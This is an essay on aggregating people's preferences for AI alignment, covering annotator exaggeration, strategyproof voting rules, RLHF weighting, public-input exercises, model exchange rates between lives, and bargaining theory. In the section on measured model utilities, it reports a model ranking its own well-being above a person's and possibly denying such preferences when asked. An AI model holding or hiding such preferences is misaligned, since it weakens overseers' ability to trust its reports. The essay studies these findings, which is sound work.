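### Reasons to exaggerate

When the strength of a preference counts, people can gain by overstating it. With the original numbers, the frank answer beats the referral 30 points to 20. If Tom triples his numbers, the referral gets 40 and wins. Priya can then double hers, and the frank answer wins again.

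Dividing by the standard deviation defeats this tactic but not all others. Suppose Tom judges ten pairs and would pay $5 for his preferred answer in each. He prefers the first answer in five pairs and the second in the other five. If we count prices for the second answer as negative, his standard deviation is 5, so each preference has a strength of 1. If he instead names $0 for every pair except the prognosis question, his standard deviation falls to 1.5 and the strength of his preference on that question rises to 3.3. This is worth doing if he expects to get his way on the other nine anyway.

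Making people pay the prices they name would discourage exaggeration, but it would also give richer people more influence. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators had little reason to exaggerate, since they earned an hourly wage and a bonus for agreeing with each other. That bonus makes sense if everyone is estimating one developer's preference, but it rewards people for guessing what others will say when they are supposed to report their own preferences.

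People can also manipulate training when they aren't asked how strongly they prefer something. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotators may benefit from lying about simple choices, because standard reward models approximate the Borda count. It suggests collecting more detailed labels as one defence. These could help developers understand disagreements, but labels that record strength also let people exaggerate.

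### Rules that remove the reason to lie

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact* shows that any such rule works as if it offered each person a menu of possible systems and chose that person's favourite. The menu depends only on what other people report, so nobody can improve their own menu by exaggerating.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. One such rule holds a separate vote on each pair of answers and ignores how strongly people feel. Another lets a randomly chosen user decide, which theorists call random dictatorship. A person's report matters only if the developer draws their name, and then honesty gets them what they want. Allan Gibbard showed in 1977 that if people can have any preferences over the outcomes, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that also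 respects unanimous agreement. When utilities are weighted sums of features, other rules qualify too, including majority voting on each pair.

Standard RLHF has the same average effect as random dictatorship if annotators never make mistakes, each annotator provides the same share of the labels for every question, and the trained system chooses each answer as often as the annotators did. If training instead makes the system always give the highest-scoring answer, it follows the Borda count, as before.

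Random dictatorship can greatly reduce welfare. Suppose one of 100 users gains 1,000 points from answer A, and the other 99 gain 1 point each from answer B. Choosing A produces 1,000 points, but random dictatorship chooses A only 1 percent of the time, so it averages about 108 points. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that random dictatorship's distortion has no upper limit. The losses were moderate in real data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers, where such extreme conflicts between a small group and a large one didn't arise. But *Algorithmic Impact* inferred preference strength from how consistently people chose, so the finding of moderate losses also depends on treating consistency as a common unit.

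Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), whose work *Algorithmic Impact* discusses, propose a nearly strategyproof method based on medians. A median discourages exaggeration because making an extreme number more extreme doesn't move the middle one. Suppose each person reports how much they prefer the frank answer to the referral. Priya reports 30, and Tom and Wei each report −10. The median is −10, so the referral wins. The referral would still win if Priya truthfully reported 3,000, because the median would stay at −10.

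## Whose values are counted, and with what weight

Every rule for combining preferences starts from a list of people and some facts about what each of them wants. To draw up that list, a developer has to make four choices:

- **Standing:** whose good or whose views should affect the objective. The answer could be the system's users, everyone it affects, or future people and animals too.
- **Sampling:** which of those people the developer actually asks.
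- **Attitudes:** what to count for each person, such as their stated wishes, their interests or their moral views.
- **Weight:** how much each person counts.

In the diagnosis example, the three patients have standing, but their families and doctors don't. The developer asks all three patients and counts their preferences between answers and between gambles. On the zero-one scale, each patient has a weight of 1.

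### Headcount works like a weight

The referral wins on that scale, with a total of 2. The developer could change the result by giving Priya more weight or by adding people who feel as she does.

| | Frank | Gentle | Refer to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya, Tom and Wei, each with weight 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| The same three, with weight 3 for Priya | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Three people like Priya, plus Tom and Wei, each with weight 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

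The last two rows are identical. In a sum, a group of n people who share the same utilities u and the same weight w contributes

n × w × u,

so only the product of headcount and weight matters. Three people are better evidence than one person counted three times, because one mistaken report then does less damage. But once the developer has the numbers, the objective is the same.

A skewed sample therefore has the same effect as unequal weights. Suppose an assistant has 3,000 users who ask about a diagnosis. A thousand feel as Priya does, and the rest are split evenly between Tom's view and Wei's. If everyone answered the developer's survey, the referral would beat the frank answer by 2,000 to 1,000. But if 10 percent of the people like Priya answer and only 3 percent of the others do, the frank answer wins by 100 to 60.

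The developer would get the same ranking by asking everyone and giving each person like Priya a weight of 3.3. Nobody decided that her gains matter 3.3 times as much as Tom's, and the developer might call the result a sampling error rather than a comparison between people. But anyone who then says the frank answer serves users best has unknowingly made that comparison.

Survey researchers often correct for skew by giving more weight to people from groups that rarely respond. To do this, they need to know how common each group is. Here, each response from someone like Priya would count 10 times and each of the others 33.3 times, which restores the true totals. A developer may know users' ages and countries, but probably not how many dread survival figures, and people who dread those figures may well avoid surveys about them.

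Maximin responds differently to skewed samples. If we treat the original utilities as comparable welfare levels, it chooses the gentle answer, and adding two more people like Priya changes nothing because they are no worse off than she is. If the developer leaves Priya out, maximin chooses the referral instead. So its choice doesn't depend on how many people of each kind the developer asks, but it can change if the developer misses a kind altogether.

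### Which of a person's attitudes to count

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI system could follow. For Tom, they might all point in different directions:

- **Instructions:** he types "What are my chances?"
- **Expressed intentions:** he means to ask whether treatment is worth trying.
- **Revealed preferences:** he closes the conversation whenever a percentage appears.
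- **Informed preferences:** he would want the figures if he knew that his choice of treatment depended on them.
- **Interests:** he needs enough time and calm to plan.
- **Values:** he believes that patients should hear bad news from a person.

Which kind of preference the developer counts can matter as much as the weights. Suppose Tom's informed preferences match Priya's, while Wei's are the same as his stated ones. If the developer counts informed preferences, the frank answer scores 2, the gentle answer 1.07 and the referral 1. The frank answer becomes the new winner, even though everyone still has a weight of 1.

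Gabriel finds problems with relying on any of the first five alone. Instructions can be followed too literally, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Intentions can be harmful or misinformed. The same behaviour can fit many different sets of preferences, and it gives little evidence of what people would prefer in rare situations such as emergencies. People also adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Someone who has learned to expect little from doctors may be satisfied with a poor answer from an AI system, so following stated or revealed preferences would give the least reason to improve the system for the people it serves worst.

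Using informed preferences corrects for mistakes about facts, but a fully informed person can still want to harm themselves or others. Using interests instead avoids much of this problem, and Gabriel thinks people disagree less about what makes a life go well than about what is rational to want. But a developer who knows everyone's interests still needs a way to trade one person's against another's.

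Gabriel prefers to align AI with values, by which he means people's beliefs about what is right. These can combine respect for a user's wishes with limits on harming others. But people also have moral views about situations that don't involve them, which raises a new question of standing. If ten healthy people think that patients should always hear the whole truth, and the developer counts this view like any other preference, the frank answer beats the referral by 11 to 2. Excluding hostile preferences, as Harsanyi wanted, wouldn't change this result, since these ten people mean well.

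People's choices are also an unreliable guide to their values. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites two experiments in which about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference don't allow. Li also notes that professions have standards that individual preferences may not capture. Nurses may focus on caring for the whole patient and physicians on accurate diagnosis, and pooling their preferences could hide that difference.

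### Annotators, users and company principles

In standard RLHF, annotators supply the preferences. Halpern and colleagues note that these annotators are a small group, so the reward model has to generalise from their comparisons to a much broader population of users. Large datasets often don't record who made which choice, so an outsider can't check how well the annotators represent the users or correct for any difference.

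Some indirect evidence suggests that it matters who takes part. Li describes a 2024 study in which Bergman and colleagues asked historically disadvantaged groups in the United States what rules an AI system should follow. The rules these groups gave differed from the developers'. The study doesn't show how paid annotators would have answered, but it suggests that leaving such groups out could change the objective.

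Even a perfectly representative group of annotators may not give minorities proportionate influence on what the system does. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer one answer and 40 percent prefer another. The Bradley-Terry model fits this with a gap of about 0.41 between the two answers' scores. If the language model was equally likely to give either answer before training, and training multiplies each probability by e^(10 × score), the majority's answer ends up with a 98 percent chance. Halpern and colleagues call this kind of narrowing "preference collapse".

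A developer could instead train on ratings from users, who are closer to the people the system serves. But if every rating counts equally, a user who rates 50 answers has 50 times the weight of a user who rates one. People who gave up on the assistant after a bad experience have no weight.

Companies also write principles for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, the company revises the document as it learns about users' needs and receives public feedback. Written principles are easier to inspect and criticise than a reward model. But someone must still choose them and decide what happens when they conflict, which Halpern and colleagues point out is another way of aggregating preferences. When a company's staff make these choices, the public's influence depends on what the staff think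 people want and how much they decide to act on it.

### Asking the public

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI tried to involve the public more directly by recruiting about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking, and scored criteria for a good answer.

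OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec by having a reasoning model apply the document to rank the same answers. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most often about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested changes to the Model Spec, and tested whether the changes increased agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a reasoning model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some points that the automated method missed, for example that participants would want the system to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

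OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company said it was less likely to change the rules that override all others. It reported changes to the Model Spec but no test of whether a model behaved differently as a result. It also didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

The exercise shows that public input can change a company's written principles. It is much weaker evidence about how to settle conflicts, because OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later work. The 80 percent figure could mean that each participant agreed with the Model Spec four times out of five, or that four fifths of the participants always agreed and the rest never did. In the second case, following the Model Spec would consistently override the same people's preferences.

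The sample also affects how much weight each person's values get. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population. If everyone in the world has standing and each participant counts equally, a US resident had roughly 12 times the weight of the average person elsewhere. If only OpenAI's users have standing, that ratio depends on where those users live. So we have to decide whom the sample should represent before we can say how skewed it was.

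In a follow-up that used the same prompts, OpenAI asked participants to rate each criterion from −10 to 10. The sign showed whether they wanted the assistant to meet or avoid the criterion, and the size showed how much they cared. Adding up these ratings would bring back the problem that people use rating scales differently.

### The weights a model applies

Even if developers choose weights carefully, their model may apply different ones. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how language models trade off the lives and well-being of different groups.

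They repeatedly showed a model two outcomes and asked which it preferred, varying the order. They then fitted utilities to the answers, much as developers fit a reward model. To compare lives in different countries, they fitted a curve to the utilities for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives. The exchange rate between two countries is the number of lives in one that gives the same utility as some number of lives in the other. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about 10 lives in the United States were worth as much as 1 in Japan. Nigerian and Pakistani lives had some of the highest values, and British and American lives had the lowest. The model also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues add that a model may deny having such preferences when someone asks it directly.

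Measuring these rates doesn't require a common unit for different people's welfare, because all the utilities come from one model's answers. The rates measure the weight each person gets in those answers, not how much each person gains. A developer can therefore use them to detect unequal weighting, but not to determine the right weighting.

Small differences in utility also have a large effect on the exchange rates. If a is 1 for both countries, one Japanese life is worth 10 American lives when b is 2.3 higher for Japan, but only 5 when it is 1.6 higher. A change that hardly affects how the model ranks outcomes can therefore halve the rate. The rates are also hard to interpret because the model is asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. Its answer might reflect what a piece of news suggests about the rest of the world as well as the value of the lives mentioned.

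Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities they measured stayed much the same when they changed details such as the language or phrasing of the question. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task instead, asking five models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no such task. The models' ranking of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size could turn GPT-4o's rate of 10 to 1 into 4 to 1 or 25 to 1.

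Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. All five models ranked Global South countries higher, relative to their own averages, when writing a video script, and Global North countries higher when given no writing task. An audit that only asks questions without a writing task would therefore measure one end of each model's range.

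It is also unclear how much these preferences affect what models do. *Utility Engineering* reports that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time when they could answer freely. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used a more demanding test, which measured whether models worked harder for outcomes they ranked highly. The models were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they wrote the best translation or incident report. The paper reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour.

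A rate of 10 to 1 is therefore weak evidence that a model would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person. It is stronger evidence that equal treatment doesn't appear automatically, and that a developer who wants it has to test for it in the settings where people will use the model.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities by training it to match a simulated citizen assembly, and found that this reduced its political bias. Language models played the citizens, using profiles from US census data, and each citizen was equally likely to be a Democrat or a Republican. This design counted only people in the United States and gave no weight to the views of people who support neither party.

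### Principles that different people could accept

Gabriel doubts that developers should look for the true moral theory and build it into AI. Even if they found it, many reasonable people would remain unconvinced, and the system would impose its makers' morality on them. He looks instead for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and considers three ways to find them.

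The first is to start from what people already agree on, such as human rights. People can support the same right for different reasons, religious or secular. As in the kindergarten example, rights can also settle some conflicts without comparing anyone's welfare. If a patient who asks has a right to hear their prognosis, the assistant should tell Priya hers, however much other users dislike frankness. But Tom might also have a right not to hear his, and an assistant that treats everyone alike can't respect both. The developer could rank one right above the other without measuring Priya's and Tom's welfare, but the ranking would ignore how much each of them stands to lose. Ranking rights also doesn't help when two patients have the same right and there is only one appointment.

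Apparent agreement on values can also hide disagreement and leave some groups out. Gabriel cites a review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found them converging on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but disagreeing about what the principles meant and how to apply them. Companies had written more of the documents than any other group, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little representation. Any consensus among the documents may therefore depend on who wrote them.

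Another approach is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know who they will be or what they believe. Gabriel suggests that they would want AI to be safe and under human control, and might insist that it bring the greatest benefit to the people who are worst off. Like maximin, that last principle requires level comparisons. In the diagnosis example, a developer would still need to know whether Priya with a referral is worse off than Tom with a frank answer, because the veil makes people impartial without providing that comparison.

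Gabriel's third approach is to combine people's views, either by continually adding up their preferences or by letting them discuss and vote on principles. He thinks voting can give decisions a legitimacy that a good argument alone can't, but he asks whether the voters should be individuals or states. Giving each state one vote would treat states equally, but a resident of Tuvalu would have more than 100,000 times the weight of a resident of India. Giving each person one vote would treat people equally, but India would have more than 100,000 times the influence of Tuvalu. A vote can't settle which rule to use, because someone would first have to choose how to count that vote.

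None of the three approaches gives a general way to avoid comparing people's welfare. Gabriel's proposal is still useful, because people can agree to count everyone equally without claiming that everyone gains equally. The weights are then a moral judgement with public support, which is easier to defend than a measurement nobody can make. However, people have to support the actual weights, not just a word like "fairness".

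### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition might seem to avoid the problem by changing people's wishes until they no longer conflict. In the description Gabriel quotes, people would know more and would have "grown up farther together".

Extrapolating people's wishes could remove conflicts that come from mistakes. If Tom fears survival figures only because he thinks they are always hopeless, better information might lead him to agree with Priya. Where everyone's extrapolated wishes agree, the Pareto principle is enough, without any comparison between people.

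But Tom could know everything about his illness and still not want to hear the figures from an assistant. Suppose extrapolation changes Tom's mind but not Wei's. On the zero-one scale, the frank answer now beats the referral by 2 to 1. If Wei had a weight of 3, the referral would win by 3 to 2. A system that acted only where everyone agrees would leave this conflict unsettled, and any other system would have to weigh Wei against the other two.

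Extrapolation also requires someone to decide who "we" are and whom we imagine growing up together. Tom might have become more like Priya if he had grown up among people who speak openly about death, and Priya might have become more like Tom in a community that thinks such talk is cruel. Their wishes could converge either way, and the developer would see unanimous support for whichever answer the imagined upbringing favoured.

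### Choices that come before any vote

Seth Baum argued in a 2017 paper, which Gabriel cites, that social choice can't settle whose views an AI system should include (standing), how it should find out those views (measurement) or how it should combine them (aggregation), so its designers have to decide. Telling the system to do what society wants is an incomplete instruction, because what society wants depends on these decisions. Asking society to make them raises the same three questions again.

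The argument applies to all the proposals above, including extrapolated volition. It doesn't follow that the answers are arbitrary, or that an AI company should give them. A legislature could decide who has standing, for example, and people could criticise or change its decision. But the legislature would also rely on earlier decisions about who can vote, so using one would make the starting point more accountable but wouldn't remove the need for it.

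Designers can also check how much their choices matter. In the diagnosis example, the frank answer wins on the zero-one scale only if Priya's weight is above 2. If people like Priya were 1.5 times as likely to answer the survey, the result wouldn't change. It also wouldn't change if designers gave them 1.5 times the weight because they have urgent plans to make. But the two together would give them 2.25 times the weight, and the frank answer would win.

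## Whether there has to be one objective

All the conflicts so far come from using one objective for people who want different things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should stop looking for such an objective and instead give each kind of AI system norms suited to its job, negotiated by the people it affects.

### The argument against aggregating preferences

Their argument has five steps:

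1. Adding up people's preferences means comparing them, and utility theory doesn't justify any particular comparison.
2. Even with a justified comparison, finding the plan that best satisfies everyone's preferences would be too complex for any system.
3. No developer who could build such an impartial system has an incentive to do so.
4. People with different values can still agree on what a system in a given role should and shouldn't do.
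5. Developers should therefore align each system with norms for its role that the affected people could agree to.

Harsanyi's theorem supports the claim about utility theory, because it leaves the weights open. But this shows only that a comparison needs a justification from outside utility theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept some comparisons themselves. If going without a mask spares one person some inconvenience but makes another severely ill, they think the illness should count for more. They also mention partial comparability as a possible solution. So their objection is strong against a developer who claims to know exactly how much weight to give Priya, and much weaker against one who uses a range of weights.

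The complexity argument comes from economists such as Friedrich Hayek, who doubted that a central planner could collect and process the information that markets handle piece by piece. It is a good argument against one AI system running the world for everyone's benefit, but choosing between three ways of delivering a prognosis is a far smaller problem. Working out what everyone would agree to can also be very hard. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, support an agreement-based approach but admit that finding the ideal agreement may take more resources than anyone has. They suggest approximations that take fewer resources. One is to fix a weight for each person's welfare in advance, with equal weights as a reasonable default, and maximise expected utility, which brings back a weighted sum.

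Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect "a tyranny of creator values" rather than impartial benevolence, because AI companies have to raise money and obey the governments where they are based. But a company that won't serve everyone impartially may not negotiate fairly either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that negotiated norms require less goodwill, because everyone gains from cooperating and loses by breaking the agreement. That is plausible for rival companies or governments, which can retaliate, but Tom, who is ill and needs the assistant, has little to bargain with.

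### Norms for a role

Self-driving cars, for example, should follow the rules of the road. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that language model training already works partly in this way, because developers often ask annotators whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would enjoy it. An annotator who dreads hearing survival figures can still judge that a frank answer is right for a patient who asks for one. If two annotators disagree about that, they disagree about what a good assistant does, and there are no personal gains to weigh against each other.

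Norms can also override what a majority wants. Most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto. With a veto, nobody has to add up anyone's enjoyment, but somebody first has to decide that the copyright holders' objection is serious enough to justify a veto.

Medicine already has norms for giving bad news. Li points out that nurses and physicians share the principles of respecting autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and being just, even though their training differs. Priya could appeal to autonomy and Tom to avoiding harm, so they could both accept all four principles and still disagree about the hospital's policy.

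Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that people with bad values may negotiate bad norms. Where bribery is common, people might want an assistant that helps them arrange bribes. They would first set a floor that no negotiation can lower, requiring the system to be competent within limits set by accuracy, honesty and the law. The floor would rule out telling Tom a comforting lie, even if the lie helped him keep to his treatment. But it would let the assistant choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest clinician does, so the frank and gentle answers both pass. The referral is also within the limits. The floor removes some terrible options but doesn't settle the conflict between the three patients.

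### Giving each patient their own answer

So far in the diagnosis example, the assistant has treated everyone alike. Suppose instead that each patient can choose how to hear the news. As before, Priya has a weight of w, and Tom and Wei each have a weight of 1.

| | Frank for everyone | Refer everyone | Each patient chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | w | 0 | w |
| Tom | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wei | 0 | 1 | 1 |
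| Total | w | 2 | w + 2 |

Letting patients choose gives the highest total for every positive w. It also gives everyone their favourite answer, so the Pareto principle is enough to recommend it and nobody has to compare Priya's welfare with Tom's.

Kazeev and Phan describe three ways to build variety into a model, taken from Sorensen and colleagues. A steerable model adopts whatever perspective the user asks for, which is what the patients need. A model with "Overton pluralism" presents a range of reasonable answers together, but that would show Tom the survival figures. A model with "distributional pluralism" gives each answer as often as the population favours it. If its answers don't depend on who is asking, Priya gets the frank answer only a third of the time, just as if a randomly chosen user had decided. A developer could also offer several models, perhaps one frank and one cautious,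 and let people pick.

Even a personalised assistant needs a default for people it doesn't know. It could ask, but a question about whether someone wants to hear their chances may itself be frightening. Suppose it has to act without asking, and there is a probability p that the user is like Priya and otherwise like Tom or Wei. The frank answer has an expected value of p × w and the referral has an expected value of 1 − p, so the frank answer is better when

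p > 1 ÷ (1 + w).

The assistant should be frank only when p is above 50 percent if w is 1, or above 25 percent if w is 3. The right default depends on how bad each mistake is for the person who suffers it, so the developer is comparing people again. The comparison matters less as the assistant learns more about a user.

### Decisions that people have to share

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend separate systems where one person's use hardly affects anyone else. In those cases, people who can't agree lose only the benefits of cooperating. Other decisions can't be divided up this way.

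Suppose a hospital's computer system must either release all test results immediately, with the assistant's explanation, or hold them all until a doctor has called. Priya wants the first policy, and Tom and Wei want the second. A personalised assistant can't help, because the hospital has already decided when everyone gets the news. The totals are again w for the first policy and 2 for the second.

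Limits on dangerous help also have to be shared. A carer may need to know how much of a painkiller is dangerous, while someone else could use the same answer to poison a relative. Users can't each set their own limit, because the harm would fall on someone else. Levine and colleagues say that users should not be able to steer an assistant into severely or permanently harming others, or into stopping other people's assistants from achieving their goals. Deciding which milder or less likely harms to guard against still requires weighing the carer's need against a potential victim's safety.

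People who want the same thing can still conflict when resources are limited. Tom and Wei both want a referral, but the doctor may have only one appointment left this week. Giving each of them a personal assistant wouldn't resolve the conflict, because there would still be only one appointment.

### What people choose as a compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested how people want to settle shared decisions. They compared adding up gains with Nash's rule, which multiplies them. Participants in the United States imagined that their local health department wanted advice on three proposals affecting three equally large groups, and chose the "best compromise". The proposals shortened waits or journeys, lengthened lives or made medical visits cheaper. One scenario offered these savings per visit:

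| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding the gains favours proposal 2, and multiplying them favours proposal 3. When each gain could be 1, 51 or 101, the two rules disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios, and the main test used 18 of those.

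The test had four versions, each with 102 participants. One showed bar charts in which area represented the sum, one showed three-dimensional boxes in which volume represented the product, one showed both, and one showed only the numbers. Each version produced 216 responses to scenarios where the rules disagreed.

| Charts shown | Chose the product's favourite | Chose the sum's favourite |
|---|---|---|
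| Area | 76% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |
| None | 54% | 17% |

Random guessing would give 33 percent for each. The product did best even with the area charts, which should have helped the sum. Participants also preferred the product's choices to maximin's, and to those of a sum with a penalty for inequality. The latter result held for every penalty size except two, where both rules always gave the same choice.

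It is less clear that people were thinking about bargaining. Moore and colleagues don't suppose that participants were multiplying in their heads. When the same option was best under both rules, only 42 percent of participants without charts chose it, so many in that group weren't reliably following either rule. The words "best compromise" may also have steered people towards the middle option, and a question about which proposal does the most good might have produced different answers.

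The product rule ranks options exactly as a sum of logarithms does, so a planner who gives priority to the worse-off could also use it without any bargaining or agreement. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves that the rule is a compromise between utilitarianism and egalitarianism that leans towards utilitarianism. The experiment also avoided the hardest part of the problem, which is comparing things like Tom's dread and Priya's need to plan, because every scenario measured all three groups' gains in the same unit, such as dollars or years of life.

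### Language models as negotiators

Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to a 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers also favored the product over the sum. But when the rules agreed, it did no better than chance in three of the four versions of the main test. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

Levine and colleagues later tested whether models can find agreements themselves. They gave four newer models cases in which breaking a rule might benefit everyone, such as opening a protected file when its owner can't be reached. Models that simulated a negotiation between the affected people scored almost perfectly, although the researchers had written the correct answers.

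Models have done worse when they had to bargain for competing groups. In a study by Ali (2026), *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, copies of the model Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups. One copy chose which of four plans to put to a vote, and any "no" vote left every group with its fallback. Two of the plans benefited everyone, but the proposer offered one of them in only 6 of 60 games, even though another representative had asked for such a plan every time. When the proposer also saw how many groups each plan would help, the number rose to 31, about as many as random choice would give. The voters approved every plan that helped everyone, and a group that stood to lose always voted no.

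Buying and selling shows a similar pattern. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), models reached deals easily, but Claude reached an efficient deal only 21 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 only 15 percent. A deal was efficient if neither side could gain without the other losing. For both models, only about 8 percent of deals were both efficient and fair. An efficient deal counted as fair if the split was no more lopsided than about 72 to 28.

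### Whether agreement avoids comparison

Each voter in Ali's games only had to know whether its own group would do better than its fallback, so no voter had to compare groups. But someone has to set the fallbacks, and Nash's rule is as sensitive to them here as in the diagnosis example. In the health department scenario, the rule would switch to proposal 2 if the fallback were a $100 rise in the price of a visit for everyone, because the products would then be about 4.1 million for proposal 2 and 3.4 million for proposal 3.

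Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a fair agreement might be one that benefits everyone compared with a fair starting point. The developer then has to say what makes a starting point fair. Priya can hold out for the frank answer because her friend is a nurse. Someone who thinks this is unfair to Tom probably thinks that Tom would be worse off than Priya without an agreement, which is a level comparison.

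Starting from equal shares avoids that judgement. Priya, Tom and Wei could each be entitled to 20 minutes of a doctor's time and trade minutes with each other. Minutes are easy to compare, but if Wei needs 40 to understand his treatment and Priya needs five, equal shares ignore the difference. The usual reason for giving Wei more is that going without the extra time would be worse for him than for Priya.

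Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains that the utilitarian and egalitarian bargaining rules need utility numbers with a concrete meaning, while Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule do not. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could gain. If the fallback is each patient's worst answer, it gives Priya a one-in-two chance of the frank answer, while Nash's rule gives her one in three. Both rules use the same facts about the patients, so someone still has to choose which kind of equality matters. Peitler and Schlag prove that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, like Nash's, is inconsistent with a combined ranking that maximises expected utility.

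Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "multimatum"*, write that "any theory of compromise requires interpersonal utility comparisons". Their theory, for two people, gives each policy a score for each person, equal to the fraction of possible policies that the person likes no better. It picks the policy whose lower score of the two is highest. Suppose Priya and Tom must agree on how much of the available survival data the assistant gives, from 0 to 100 percent. Priya wants as much as possible and Tom as little as possible. The compromise is 50 percent, which scores 0.5 for both.

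They also describe a procedure that leads rational players to this result. Priya proposes a set of policies. Tom either picks one of them or replies with a set at least as large, from which Priya must pick. A referee can run the procedure without knowing what either person wants, but has to decide how to measure the size of a set. If policies above 50 percent count twice as much as those below, the compromise moves to 62.5 percent. The procedure therefore compares the two people on a scale the referee chose. As with the Borda count, though, that scale doesn't have to measure welfare.

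### Comparing complaints

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a version of contractualism that doesn't rely on bargaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his definition, under which an act is wrong if any set of principles "that no one could reasonably reject" would rule it out. Darwall's *Contractualism, Root and Branch* explains that Scanlon had come to doubt that the idea of well-being could play every role that theories like utilitarianism give it. Contractualists instead consider whether a principle's effects on someone give that person good grounds to reject it.

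That still seems to involve comparing people. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, replies that a utilitarian who adds up welfare needs cardinal comparisons, while a contractualist needs only a yes-or-no answer about whether one person's reason for rejecting a principle is sufficient, given everyone else's reasons.

Comparing reasons can give different results from adding up welfare. Suppose Grey has an organ that would give White more extra years of life than it gives Grey. Adding up years favours taking it. But if everyone had to give up an organ whenever someone else would benefit more, nobody, including White, could count on keeping their organs. Scanlon thinks this makes it unreasonable for White to reject a principle that lets Grey keep the organ.

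In another of Scanlon's examples, a technician is in great pain and can be helped only by interrupting a televised match. If enough people are watching, their summed enjoyment would outweigh the pain. Scanlon thinks their enjoyment isn't relevant to this decision, so their number doesn't matter. The same reasoning could protect the heretic from a million fanatics.

Whether people can avoid a burden also matters. Scanlon points out that someone who finds promises burdensome can decline to make them. Similarly, if the assistant gives a prognosis only to patients who ask, Tom can avoid hearing his by not asking. If it never gives one, Priya can't get hers even by asking. Her complaint may therefore be stronger than his, even if hearing a prognosis would distress him as much as not hearing one would distress her.

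But some cases still require judging whose burden is greater. Scanlon used to compare complaints only one against one. That made it hard to explain why a rescuer should save five strangers instead of one, so he now lets equally strong reasons counterbalance each other. In the hospital's decision about test results, if all three complaints are equally serious, Priya's counterbalances Tom's, which leaves Wei's, so the hospital should wait for the doctor. If Priya's is more serious, we need to know whether it counterbalances both of theirs, which is much like asking whether w is above 2. Scanlon accepts that comparing unequal burdens requires some rate of equivalence, such as how many cases of paraplegia balance one death. He knows of no satisfactory general account of when many smaller burdens outweigh a few larger ones.

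The philosopher Gerald Gaus proposed a test that avoids such judgements. A rule passes as long as each person has reason, by their own standards, to prefer it to having no rule. Scanlon objects that a single person who thinks some people don't deserve help could then block any duty to help them. Under Scanlon's own test, that person's objection is weighed against the reasons of the people who need help, so somebody has to judge which are stronger.

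Robbins would have called that an ethical judgement, and Scanlon could largely agree, since contractualism doesn't claim to measure satisfaction scientifically. Scanlon also allows that some questions about reasons may have no definite answer. A hospital that faced such a question would still have to decide when to release the results, perhaps by a vote.
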